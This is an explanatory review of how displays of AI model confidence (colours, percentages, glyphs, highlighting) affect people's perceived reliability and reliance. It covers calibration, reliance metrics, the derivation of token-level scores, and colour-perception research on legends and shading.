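# Visual encodings of model uncertainty and their effects on perceived reliability and reliance

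## Model confidence, displays of it, and how people's responses are measured

AI systems that sort images, forecast events or write text make mistakes, and many can give a number for how likely each output is to be right. A visual encoding of model uncertainty is a rule for displaying this number, for example as a colour, a degree of fading or blur, a percentage, or a word such as "low". Designers add these displays hoping that people will rely on outputs that are probably right and check those that are probably wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction, data visualisation and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) run experiments to test whether they do.

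Suppose a traveller asks an AI system about a flight, and it answers, "This flight will leave on time." The screen could show this sentence in plain black text, in black text on a pale orange background, in light grey text, or in black text followed by "70%". The model, its answer and its confidence of 0.7 are the same in all four versions, and only the encoding differs. The orange background and grey text are overlays, which change the look of the output itself. A glyph is a small symbol beside the output, such as a warning triangle.

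In the plain version, the traveller has only the wording to go on. Orange helps only someone who knows what it stands for, and grey could mean "unimportant" as easily as "unsure". The percentage is also ambiguous, because the traveller isn't told what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight American chatbot users mock-up answers to a question about a medicine's side effects. The answers were marked with high and low labels, percentages (85% and 30%), or check marks and warning symbols, or were worded with more or less assurance. Some participants took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Several switched between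 interpretations during their interview. The sample is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but it does show that people can understand the word "confidence" in different ways.

### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

In this report, model confidence is the probability that an output is correct, as estimated by the model or an added method. Uncertainty is its complement, so a confidence of 0.7 is an uncertainty of 0.3. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, for example, 70% of the outputs marked 70% are correct. Checking calibration requires a large batch of outputs with known outcomes.

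A display of a model's confidence can be useless even when the model is perfectly calibrated, as Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. If 80% of flights leave on time, a system that predicts "on time" with 80% confidence for every flight is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a traveller tell which flight to avoid. Confidence also has to be higher on correct outputs than on incorrect ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity and uses a mathematical model of a person taking AI advice to derive how it trades off against accuracy. In some settings, the person makes better decisions with a less accurate system whose confidence distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones than with a more accurate system whose confidence does not.

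Calibration matters most when a system changes its behaviour or appearance at a confidence threshold. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a breast-cancer classifier that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates a chance of error above 5%. The doctor would lose time reviewing correct predictions if the classifier were underconfident, and unreliable predictions would guide treatment without a doctor's review if it were overconfident.

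A single number also merges two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation in the thing the model predicts or in the measurements it uses, such as the results of an imperfect medical test. More data of the same kind will not reduce it, though a better test might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. For example, a cancer classifier trained on few young patients will be less reliable for young patients, and more data about them would help. If the traveller's 30% reflects the ordinary unpredictability of weather, looking further into the flight will gain little, but if the model had little training data from this airport, someone who knows the airport may do better than the model. Bhatt and colleagues note that most models express aleatoric uncertainty and few express epistemic uncertainty, so a high number can accompany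 an output of a kind that was rare in the training data.

### What people say and what they do

Perceived reliability is a judgement of how accurate or dependable an output or a system is. For example, the traveller might tell a researcher that the system is right about nine times in ten. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and the traveller might show it by agreeing with the statement "I can depend on this system". Reliance is accepting, checking, editing or rejecting an output, and the traveller might show it by booking the flight.

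Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgement also affect what people do. For example, a clerk rushing to meet a deadline may accept the output of a system they distrust. Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 5,151 people rated how accurate a chatbot's answer seemed and how much they trusted the chatbot. Such ratings provide evidence about perceived reliability and trust, but don't show whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

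Research on trust relies heavily on questionnaires. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies from four databases, published between January 2023 and June 2025, that tested how a design feature affects trust. Of these, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, 7 combined questions with another method, and 2 measured only behaviour. Twelve gave no definition of trust. The others most often used an older definition from automation research, which describes trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

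Only 3 of the 33 studies dealt with how a system communicates confidence, compared with 20 on explanations. The three averaged 151 participants, and all used simulated AI systems. One compared hedged with assertive phrasing, one attached different numerical scores to the same responses, and one showed clearly right or wrong answers with and without expressed confidence. The search terms centred on trust, so the search would often have missed experiments that recorded only reliance. The literature on uncertainty displays is larger than these three papers, but little recent work examines how confidence displays change trust.

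### The advice-taking experiment

In the standard way to measure reliance, a participant looks at a case (a skin lesion, a news headline, a flight) and answers alone. The participant then sees the AI system's output, with or without a mark of confidence, and keeps or changes the first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice in the right cases, and 20 of them used this sequence. To test an encoding, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the display, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the display.

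Four of the 22 studies, some of which ran both designs, showed the output together with the case, so participants answered only once. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this design because few real workplaces collect an unaided answer first and because people may cling to a guess they have already made. However, an unaided first answer gives researchers a baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that they can then compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of the person's and the AI system's judgements, as well as with either judgement alone. Results from both designs call for caution because 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI.

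Two simple measures describe how much people follow advice, though neither alone shows whether following it was a good idea. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI system's. The switch rate is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice, and some researchers count only cases in which the person and the system disagreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams switched 68% of the time on average. The rate was 82% when two AI systems gave the same correct answer and 45% when they disagreed, even when one was right.

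Overreliance and underreliance bring correctness in. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the fraction of tasks on which the participant's decision matched the AI system's, out of all tasks where the system was wrong. Underreliance is the fraction on which the two differed, out of all tasks where the system was right. With a first answer available, researchers can be more exact. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates four outcomes for the cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict:

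| First answer | AI advice | Participant then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | keeps the answer | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | switches | overreliance |
| wrong | right | switches | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | keeps the answer | incorrect self-reliance |

When a person's first answer matches the system's advice, the experiment cannot show whether the person relied on that advice. A traveller who expected an on-time departure and then reads that the flight will be on time may have ignored the screen. So "overreliance" has two meanings in the literature. The definition in *From Text to Trust* includes cases where the person and the system independently make the same mistake, while the four-way table leaves them out. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used the first approach, ten the second, and two a third, so rates from different papers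 often cannot be compared.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest. When the AI system contradicted a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answer.

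Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a person can check it by running a search, clicking on a cited source, or asking the system for its grounds. A laboratory can log all of these actions, but ordinary chat records capture only some. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, and 28.7% of those replies asked for support or disputed the answer. When an answer contained uncertainty cues, the odds that the user asked for support rather than accepted the answer were about 10% higher, and the odds that the user disputed it rather than accepted it were about 4% higher. These are associations, and the records do not include source clicks or browsing elsewhere, so a user who confirmed the answer in a new tab and then continued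 the chat counts as having accepted it.

### From reliance to accuracy

For a yes/no task, a short formula connects what people accept with how often they end up right. Let p be the AI system's accuracy, a the share of its right outputs that people accept, and b the share of its wrong outputs that they accept. Then

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The first term covers right outputs that people accepted, and the second covers wrong outputs that they rejected. Rejecting a wrong output gives a person the right answer only when there are two possible answers. When there are more, the person still has to find the right one. Underreliance, as *From Text to Trust* uses the term, is 1 − a, and overreliance is b.

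Take an invented system that is right 80% of the time. Without any display of confidence, people accept 90% of its right outputs and half of its wrong ones. Two displays then change their behaviour in different ways:

| | a | b | Outputs accepted, per 100 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82 | 0.82 |
| Display that lowers both rates by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 72 | 0.76 |
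| Display that lowers only b, to 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 78 | 0.86 |

Both displays reduce overreliance and the number of outputs accepted. One raises accuracy by four points, while the other lowers it by six, to below the 0.80 people would have scored by accepting everything. Accuracy can fall because right outputs outnumber wrong ones. With 80 right outputs for every 20 wrong ones, rejecting an extra tenth of each means losing 8 right answers to catch 2 wrong ones. In general, a display that makes people more cautious raises accuracy only if the fall in b, multiplied by 1 − p, exceeds the fall in a, multiplied by p. Caution therefore has to be more selective when the system is more accurate. The fall in b must be more than four times the fall in a at p = 0.8, and more than nineteen times at p = 0.95. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of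 a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses.

The overall acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of users' accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how accurate users could be if a system is right in two-thirds of cases and they accept two-thirds of its outputs. Their accuracy could range from one-third, if they reject only correct outputs, to 100%, if they reject only incorrect ones.

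Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, and the criterion, or response bias, measures how readily the person accepts outputs in general. In the table above, the harmful display mainly shifts the criterion, while the helpful one improves sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies reporting only accuracy and agreement can miss a change in how much evidence people require, because two designs may yield the same score through different patterns of error.

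A shift in the criterion can improve people's results. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 51% right on their own and the AI system got 87% right, so accepting more of its advice would have improved their results a good deal, even if they became no better at judging it. A display that encouraged general caution would have made their results worse, though it would help with a system that is wrong more often than right.

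Berger and colleagues also break a and b into parts, which shows how much a display can change them. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time on their own, that their mistakes are independent of the system's, and that they keep any answer the system agrees with. If they adopt correct advice that contradicts them 34% of the time, a is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.80. Of that, 0.70 comes from answers that were already right before people saw the system's output. The display can affect only the cases where the person and the system disagree, which made up about a third of all cases across the ten datasets.

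### When a choice counts as an error

The term "overreliance" suggests that a person made an error. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that most experiments cannot support that judgment. In their view, researchers can call a choice an error only if they gave participants enough information for an ideal reasoner to find the best choice: the possible outcomes, their probabilities, and the payoff for each combination of choice and outcome. Researchers must also judge the choice by those probabilities rather than by the actual outcome. For example, carrying an umbrella when rain is likely is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

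The paper's 2024 version, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, includes payoffs for a flight-booking task. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. Declining loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. If the chance of delay is q, the average payoff in dollars is 0.5 − 1.5q for booking and −0.5 + 1.3q for declining, so booking is better when q is below about 0.36. A traveller who sees a well-calibrated prediction of "on time, 70%" should therefore book, but one who sees "on time, 60%" should decline, even though the prediction is more likely right than wrong. A researcher who counts every rejected correct prediction as underreliance would count the second traveller's choice as underreliance 60% of the time, although declining has the higher average payoff.

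Ambiguous wording can cause a similar problem. The same paper imagines a study in which participants see the details of 20 flights, a model's prediction for each, and a figure described only as "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know that the model is 80% accurate and that each bad decision costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are late. One group also sees explanations of the predictions and follows wrong advice more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But the confidence figure could mean the chance that the model is right about flights with these features, or the chance that it is right given the features *and* this particular prediction. Only the second gives the odds of a delay directly. With the first, participants would also need to know how common delays are, so even a perfect reasoner could not work out the best choice. Researchers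 can easily fix this by defining the figure as the second quantity and explaining it to participants.

Comparisons between encodings are especially prone to confounding by differences in the information displayed. A percentage states the odds, but an orange background with no legend doesn't, so people may decide worse with the orange because they have less information, not because colour is a worse encoding. For displays that give the same information, Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of poor performance. People may start from wrong beliefs about the odds, fail to extract the information from the display, combine it badly with what they already believed, or choose poorly given what they now believe. A clearer encoding could fix the second kind of error, such as misreading a shade of orange, but a poor choice by someone who read the shade correctly needs a different remedy.

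To see how common the problem was, they examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a correct answer and real uncertainty, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in some. Only seven scored decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants. The sample predates today's chatbots. The experiments are still useful despite their faults, because random assignment can show that people who saw a marked answer were right more often than people who saw a plain one, though not that either group chose badly given what they had been told.

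## How a model's score becomes a mark on the screen

The orange background on the traveller's screen must come from a number, which a designer turns into a colour in several steps. The designer obtains a score, combines scores over a word or passage if the model scored smaller pieces, and may recalibrate the result against known outcomes. The designer then keeps the score continuous or divides it into bands, gives each value or band an appearance, and explains the result in a legend. A different choice at any step can change what the traveller sees.

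### Where scores come from

A model that picks from a fixed list, such as "on time" or "late", computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax turns these scores into class probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Raw scores of 2.0 for "on time" and 1.15 for "late" become 0.70 and 0.30. A class probability measures how strongly the model favours one class over the others on its list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the model divides the full probability between "on time" and "late" even when the airline is about to cancel the flight.

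A language model makes the same kind of calculation over its whole vocabulary for each token it writes. The generation probability measures how likely a token is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of AI-written code, gives the example of naming a new variable. Many names would work, so each gets a low probability, which a programmer may mistake for a warning of an error. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem in prose with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The word "physicist" looks moderately doubtful only because other words could easily have followed "Polish", while the actual mistake is the year, which should be 1903. In text written by reasoning models, *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) sorts the most common low-probability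 tokens into two groups: interchangeable words such as "Okay" and "Alright", and words that express real doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". A display that colours tokens by probability alone marks both groups.

A designer can also ask the model to write its confidence after its answer, as in "Confidence: 78%". This works with any model that returns text, but the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). The number also tends to be high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open reasoning models. The stated confidence clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right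 or wrong, and was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses.

If the model expresses uncertainty in words, the designer needs a table to convert phrases into numbers. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. No single table will fit every task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the hedges of 13 models with how consistently each model repeated the hedged claim when asked again. The same phrase reflected different levels of confidence in different datasets, and different phrases often reflected nearly the same level.

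Agreement among repeated answers can itself serve as the score. If the designer asks the model about the flight ten times, and seven answers mean "on time" and three mean "late", the agreement is 0.7. The software has to group answers by meaning, since "no delay expected" and "leaving as scheduled" should count together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains one method, semantic entropy, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measures how spread out the groups are. With p as the share of answers in each group, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits if all ten answers agree, 0.88 for a seven–three split and 1 for an even two-way split. The designer has to convert these values before showing them as confidence, because they are not percentages. Agreement measures how stable an answer is rather than whether it is correct, since a model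 can repeat the same mistake ten times.

Generating repeated answers also takes more computation, which Zhang and colleagues put at 10 to 20 times that of a single answer. To avoid this, they trained a small add-on model that uses the language model's internal activations from a single run to predict, phrase by phrase, how often repeated answers would fail to support each claim.

None of these sources is best everywhere. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, on four models and four dataset settings, and found none that was best overall, though methods that combined several signals did well in most conditions. The choice often depends on access, because many commercial models don't expose token probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing AI-generated text, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return them. *LLMbench* (Berry,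 2026), which describes a tool for reading two models' answers side by side, lists OpenAI's models, recent Gemini models and some open ones. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an experiment in which people compared cars, used GPT-3 instead of the newer GPT-3.5 because only GPT-3 provided token probabilities.

Even when token probabilities are available, the score of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets and scored each one twice. They computed its token probabilities once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The answers were identical, but the mean score rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the original prompt. The scores computed with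 the original prompt also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. A threshold chosen under one prompt may therefore mark a very different set of answers under another.

### From tokens to words and passages

Language models often split a word into several tokens, while readers expect one mark per word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, an experiment on AI answers to medical questions, combined the tokens in a way that is easy to reproduce. They dropped punctuation, averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities within each word, and converted the average into an uncertainty:

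u = 1 − exp(mean log-probability of the word's tokens).

Suppose a word has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Their natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.511, which average −0.436. The exponential of −0.436 is about 0.65, so u is about 0.35.

The 0.65 is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6. The product, 0.27, is the probability that the model would write exactly these three tokens in a row. Products shrink as words get longer, so a display based on them would make long words look doubtful just for being long. The geometric mean removes this penalty, but it is an average per token, not the probability of the whole word.

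Averaging can also hide a model's uncertainty. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that in five reasoning models, the later tokens of a word score higher on average than the first. The first token largely determines the word, and the rest often just complete the spelling. If a surname's first token has a probability of 0.30 and its next two have 0.98 each, the formula gives the name 0.66, about the same as the word above, despite the model's uncertainty about the name. The car-comparison study avoided averaging by scoring one token of each number, so that "47.2" took the probability of "47". However, when Zhou and colleagues removed the later tokens of each word, the scores did not consistently become better at predicting correctness.

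The problem grows with the size of the passage. In *SPANUQ*'s illustration, the whole Marie Curie sentence gets an uncertainty of 0.52, from which the reader can't tell where the mistake is. Scored by phrase, "Polish physicist" gets 0.08 and "1901" gets 0.81. *Confides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in a speech-transcription tool. A search of a White House recording for "pandas" led to a line with an average confidence of 80%, but the word itself had only 52%. The tool had also misheard "pandas" as "pan" and "panther" in the same line.

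An average over a whole answer may also measure something other than whether that answer is correct. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on mathematics and science questions, such averages separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong better than they separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For one model, their ability to separate answers to the same question was close to chance. A low score could therefore be good evidence that the question is hard but poor evidence that this particular answer is wrong.

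### Recalibration

Once a designer has scores for many outputs with known outcomes, the simplest correction is a lookup table. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% have been right 75% of the time, the screen can show 75%. This can repair calibration, but a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't make them more useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Developers can also train the model to state more accurate confidence scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues examine one method that gives a reward of z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states 0.9, the squared term subtracts 0.01 from the reward when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The expected penalty is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. When they trained a model this way, its average calibration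 improved, but its confidence did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had rarely produced low scores before, so the training had few to reward, and the model mostly shifted between a few values it already used often. Adding an earlier training stage, with examples spread evenly over the confidence scale, improved both calibration and separation across five such training methods.

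### Continuous scales, bands and thresholds

The designer now has one number per word and has to decide how much of it to show. The example word, with a probability of 0.65 and an uncertainty of 0.35, would look different under the rules of five existing displays:

| Display | Rule | The word at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* | highlight below 0.694 | highlighted |
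| *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, first version | red at 0.50 or below | unmarked |
| The same study, second version | red at 0.50 or below, green above | green |
| *LLM-FACETS* | five bands from red to dark green | light green, "High" |
| Berry | no colour above about 0.70, then pale yellow to deep red | pale yellow |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | continuous red, darker for higher u | pale red |

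A reader could judge the same word to be a likely error in the first display and safe in the third. The table simplifies slightly, because some of these displays colour tokens instead of words. The original study applied the 0.694 rule to each token, which would highlight the pieces at 0.5 and 0.6 but not the piece at 0.9.

Grouping scores into bands hides differences within a band and exaggerates those at its edges. In *LLM-FACETS*, scores of 0.61 and 0.79 are both light green, while 0.59 is yellow. A single threshold hides more. Under the 0.694 rule, a token the model almost never writes gets the same highlight as one it writes two times in three. But readers can match a band to a label more easily than they can match one shade among many. Some scores are produced in bands from the start. In *HoT* (2025), a second model rated highlighted phrases in AI answers as low, medium or high, according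 to whether each phrase mattered to the question and matched its source. In correct answers, 79.2% of the phrases were rated high. *HoT* suggests showing the rating through the opacity of the highlight.

Bands also have to suit the scores. If a designer applied the five *LLM-FACETS* bands to the stated confidence that Wang, Luo and colleagues recorded, orange and red would almost never appear, and most wrong answers would be marked green.

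A threshold also sets how many marks a reader sees, and designers sometimes choose it for that reason. The researchers chose 0.694 because it highlighted 205 characters across three programs, not because they had found that code goes wrong at that value. This allowed a fair comparison with a second display, which highlighted 203 characters that programmers had tended to edit. The number of marks can be hard to predict. Berry's tool has one button for positions where the model's probabilities were most spread out and another for tokens chosen with less than 70% probability. Berry describes the second as the lower bar, which suggests it would mark more positions, but in a comparison of two answers it marked 174 and the first marked 399.

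A threshold can instead come from the payoffs of a decision. With the flight-booking payoffs described earlier, booking is worthwhile only if the chance of an on-time departure is above about 64%, so a display for that traveller could change colour at that threshold. This requires a calibrated probability of the outcome, and a token probability is not one.

Interactive displays leave some of these choices to the reader. Villavicencio and colleagues provided a slider that limits the marks to words above a chosen uncertainty. The example word, at 0.35, stays marked with the slider at 0.3 and loses its mark at 0.4. The slider lets readers reduce the number of marks, but it can also hide an important one. Hovering over a word shows its exact value, which the colours show only approximately. *LLM-FACETS* also lists the other tokens the model might have written, and Berry's tool does so on a click.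 These alternatives help explain a low probability. If they are "soon" and "shortly", the uncertainty is about wording, but if they are "9" and "11", it is about the departure time itself. Readers get this information only for words they choose to inspect.

### Glyphs, overlays and legends

An overlay marks the exact words it concerns, so the reader doesn't have to match a symbol to a passage. But it must be distinguishable from the text's other formatting. The transcription tool that Ha and colleagues built already uses colour for speakers, yellow for search results and bold for the line being played, so it shows confidence through the opacity of an underline. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants found that coloured words guided their attention, but others called them "visual noise".

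A glyph doesn't alter the text and suits a score for a whole answer. Villavicencio and colleagues used a grey horizontal bar to represent the full scale, with a red part that grew with uncertainty. A glyph beside every doubtful word would crowd the line, and a single glyph doesn't show where an error is. Some tools therefore pair an overlay with a separate overview. Ha and colleagues put a strip of blocks above the transcript, one per segment, with fainter blocks for lower average confidence. Clicking a block plays that part of the recording. Berry's tool draws each token as a coloured cell in a grid, so readers can see clusters of uncertain tokens before they start reading.

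Any mark needs a legend that explains which direction means more doubt and what the number measures. The same word can be marked "35%" in one display and "65%" in another, because the first gives uncertainty and the second probability. *LLM-FACETS* calls 0.65 "High" confidence and suggests that non-specialists can see immediately when a model is guessing. That is too strong for a token probability, given the variable names and the "Polish physicist". A more accurate legend might read, "Darker red means the model gave this word a lower probability. Other wordings may have been possible." Villavicencio and colleagues' participants had access to exact values, but several complained that they did not know where the values came from. Sometimes the designer doesn't know either. Ha and colleagues took their scores from Amazon's transcription service, which keeps how it calculates them confidential.

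## Colour: hue, lightness and saturation

Readers follow a colour legend faster when it matches their expectations about which colours stand for larger amounts. Most people can arrange five greys from light to dark without instruction, and five reds from dull to vivid with slightly more effort. They can't do the same with red, blue, green and purple unless they borrow a rule, such as the order of the rainbow. Designers therefore tend to use different hues for categories, and lighter or more vivid versions of one hue for ordered amounts. *When Red Means Good Bad or Canada* (2021) repeats this rule of thumb. A confidence value is an ordered amount, so by this rule the traveller's orange background should get darker or more vivid as the value changes, rather than turn purple.

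Saturation is a weaker ordered dimension than lightness. Tak and Toet (2014), in *Color and Uncertainty*, review earlier work in which people associated faint colours with poor data, but saturation often worked less well than lightness. Two hues of equal saturation also didn't look equally certain. Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026), in *Understanding the opaque‑is‑more bias and saturated‑is‑more bias for colormap data visualizations*, held lightness constant and found that people still expected more saturated regions to stand for larger amounts. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, SNU HCI Lab reports that saturation follows Weber's law, so two vivid oranges must differ more in saturation than two dull ones before people notice the difference. With lightness, people made their finest distinctions near the bright end of the range.

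### Darker means more

Cartographers noticed decades ago that people shown a shaded map without a legend assume that darker regions have more of whatever the map measures. In *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019) tested whether this assumption still matters when there is a legend and whether it depends on the background.

In their first experiment, 30 people looked at eight-by-eight grids showing sightings of animals on a planet, both invented so that nobody would already associate them with particular colours. Rows stood for species, columns for times of day, and colours for the number of sightings. Participants pressed a key to report whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. Darker colours meant more sightings in half of the trials and fewer in the other half. The researchers also varied which end of the colour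 legend was at the top, so participants had to read it every time. Each person completed 1,600 trials with five colour scales, on white and black backgrounds.

Participants were right 97% of the time, so they could read the legend whether darker or lighter meant more. With three of the four scales that ran steadily from light to dark, they were faster when darker meant more, even on a black background. With the fourth, a plain grey scale, they were faster when darker meant more on a white background, but on black that advantage disappeared, and there was a slight, statistically uncertain trend towards being faster when lighter meant more.

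Schloss and colleagues propose opacity as the explanation. A grey scale on black looks like white paint of varying thickness, and people expect thicker paint to mean more. On a white page, the darkest colours also look the most opaque, so this expectation agrees with the expectation that darker means more, but on a black page the two conflict. A second experiment, with 30 participants, tested this by placing scales made by blending two colours on backgrounds that did or didn't make them look like a fading layer. The preference for dark again depended on the background, and where the two expectations conflicted, the one about opacity could cancel or reverse that preference.

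These experiments measured speed. Even when nearly everyone reads a legend correctly, a delay in reading it may matter more to someone who is busy. *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design* (2026) found that matching readers' expectations becomes more important when their attention is divided. One expectation it studied is that larger amounts will be at the top of a legend, and people also read legends faster when they are.

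The darkness of a colour can change decisions as well as reading speed. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, showed people maps with coloured bands for the probability that a wildfire would burn each area, a legend giving the probability for each colour, and an X marking their house. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents to evacuate, and lost 10 cents if they stayed and the house burned. The best strategy was to evacuate at probabilities of 40% or more. There was no time limit.

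In the first experiment, with 96 participants, people evacuated on 57% of trials when the low-risk bands were light and on 63% when they were dark. Drawing lines around the bands removed the difference, so perhaps people had found the pale bands hard to tell apart. Matzen therefore ran a second experiment with 60 new participants, in which light and dark bands alternated, making neighbours easy to distinguish. People were still more likely to evacuate from a dark band than from a light band with the same probability of burning. In the version with nine bands, the difference was statistically significant for five of them. In some cases, people were more cautious in a dark band than in a light one with a higher probability. A dark background map weakened the effect in a third experiment but did not remove it.

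The participants were playing for cents, on screens that Matzen couldn't control, and the colour scale varied a little in hue as well as lightness. The maps also didn't show an AI system's confidence. But the shade affected what people did even though the legend stated the probabilities and they had money at stake and time to look. A legend alone may not be enough to counteract a misleading choice of shade.

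### More certainty or more doubt

A designer can use darker colours to show either more confidence or more uncertainty in a model's score, whereas with animal sightings it is obvious what there is "more" of. The medical display by Villavicencio and colleagues uses darker red for more uncertainty, while the transcription tool by Ha and colleagues uses stronger blocks for more confidence. Someone who moved from one to the other and expected the same rule would trust the wrong passages.

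People's intuitions differ on whether lighter colours suggest more or less certainty. Tak and Toet cite several studies in which people took lighter features to be more certain than darker ones, yet seven of the 21 participants in their own experiment volunteered that lighter colours are less certain. An older experiment by Bisantz and colleagues, which Tak and Toet summarise, may explain the disagreement. Participants ordered colours by how certain the information seemed, and their answers depended on both the colours' contrast with the background and the wording of the task. They assigned the colours that stood out most to high uncertainty when the task directed them to look for uncertainty, and to high certainty when it asked about certainty.

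The heading of a legend can affect whether a colour scale matches the expectation that darker means more. Berry's tool colours tokens from pale yellow to deep red as their probability falls. This scale matches the expectation if the legend is headed "uncertainty", but contradicts it if the legend is headed "probability".

Dark mode adds a further difficulty, because the same software may show its output on a white page to one person and on a black page to another. Suppose the background of each word runs from white for certain to deep red for uncertain. On a white page, the doubtful words stand out. If the software keeps the same colours on a black page, the words with white backgrounds stand out most, although they need the least attention. If the scale instead runs from black to red, certain words have no visible mark and the doubtful words stand out again. But the doubtful words are then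 also the lightest, so the two expectations that Schloss and colleagues identified conflict. They advise using scales that don't look like a fading layer on any background, with darker colours for larger amounts. The drawback in running text is that every word would then have a visible colour, including those the model is sure of.

### Red, green and the limits of hue

Hue can still convey order if readers have learned a code for it. Tak and Toet looked for sets of three hues that people would accept as a scale of uncertainty. They started with six colours (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple), which give 120 ordered triples. Three people reviewed all the triples, and the researchers kept those that at least two of them judged to have some order. Including the mirror images of these triples, this left 62. Then 21 participants rated how intuitively each triple represented uncertainty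 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants rated traffic-light colours highest, whether the middle colour was orange or yellow. When asked afterwards, 14 participants wrote that red and orange suited uncertain information, and nine wrote that green suited certain information. Yellow suited the certain end of the scale next to orange and red, but the uncertain end next to green and blue. A designer therefore needs to know which other colours will be on the screen before choosing one for "medium confidence". Because participants rated colour patches on a white background, the experiment shows which colour codes people find natural, but not how accurately they would read them in use.

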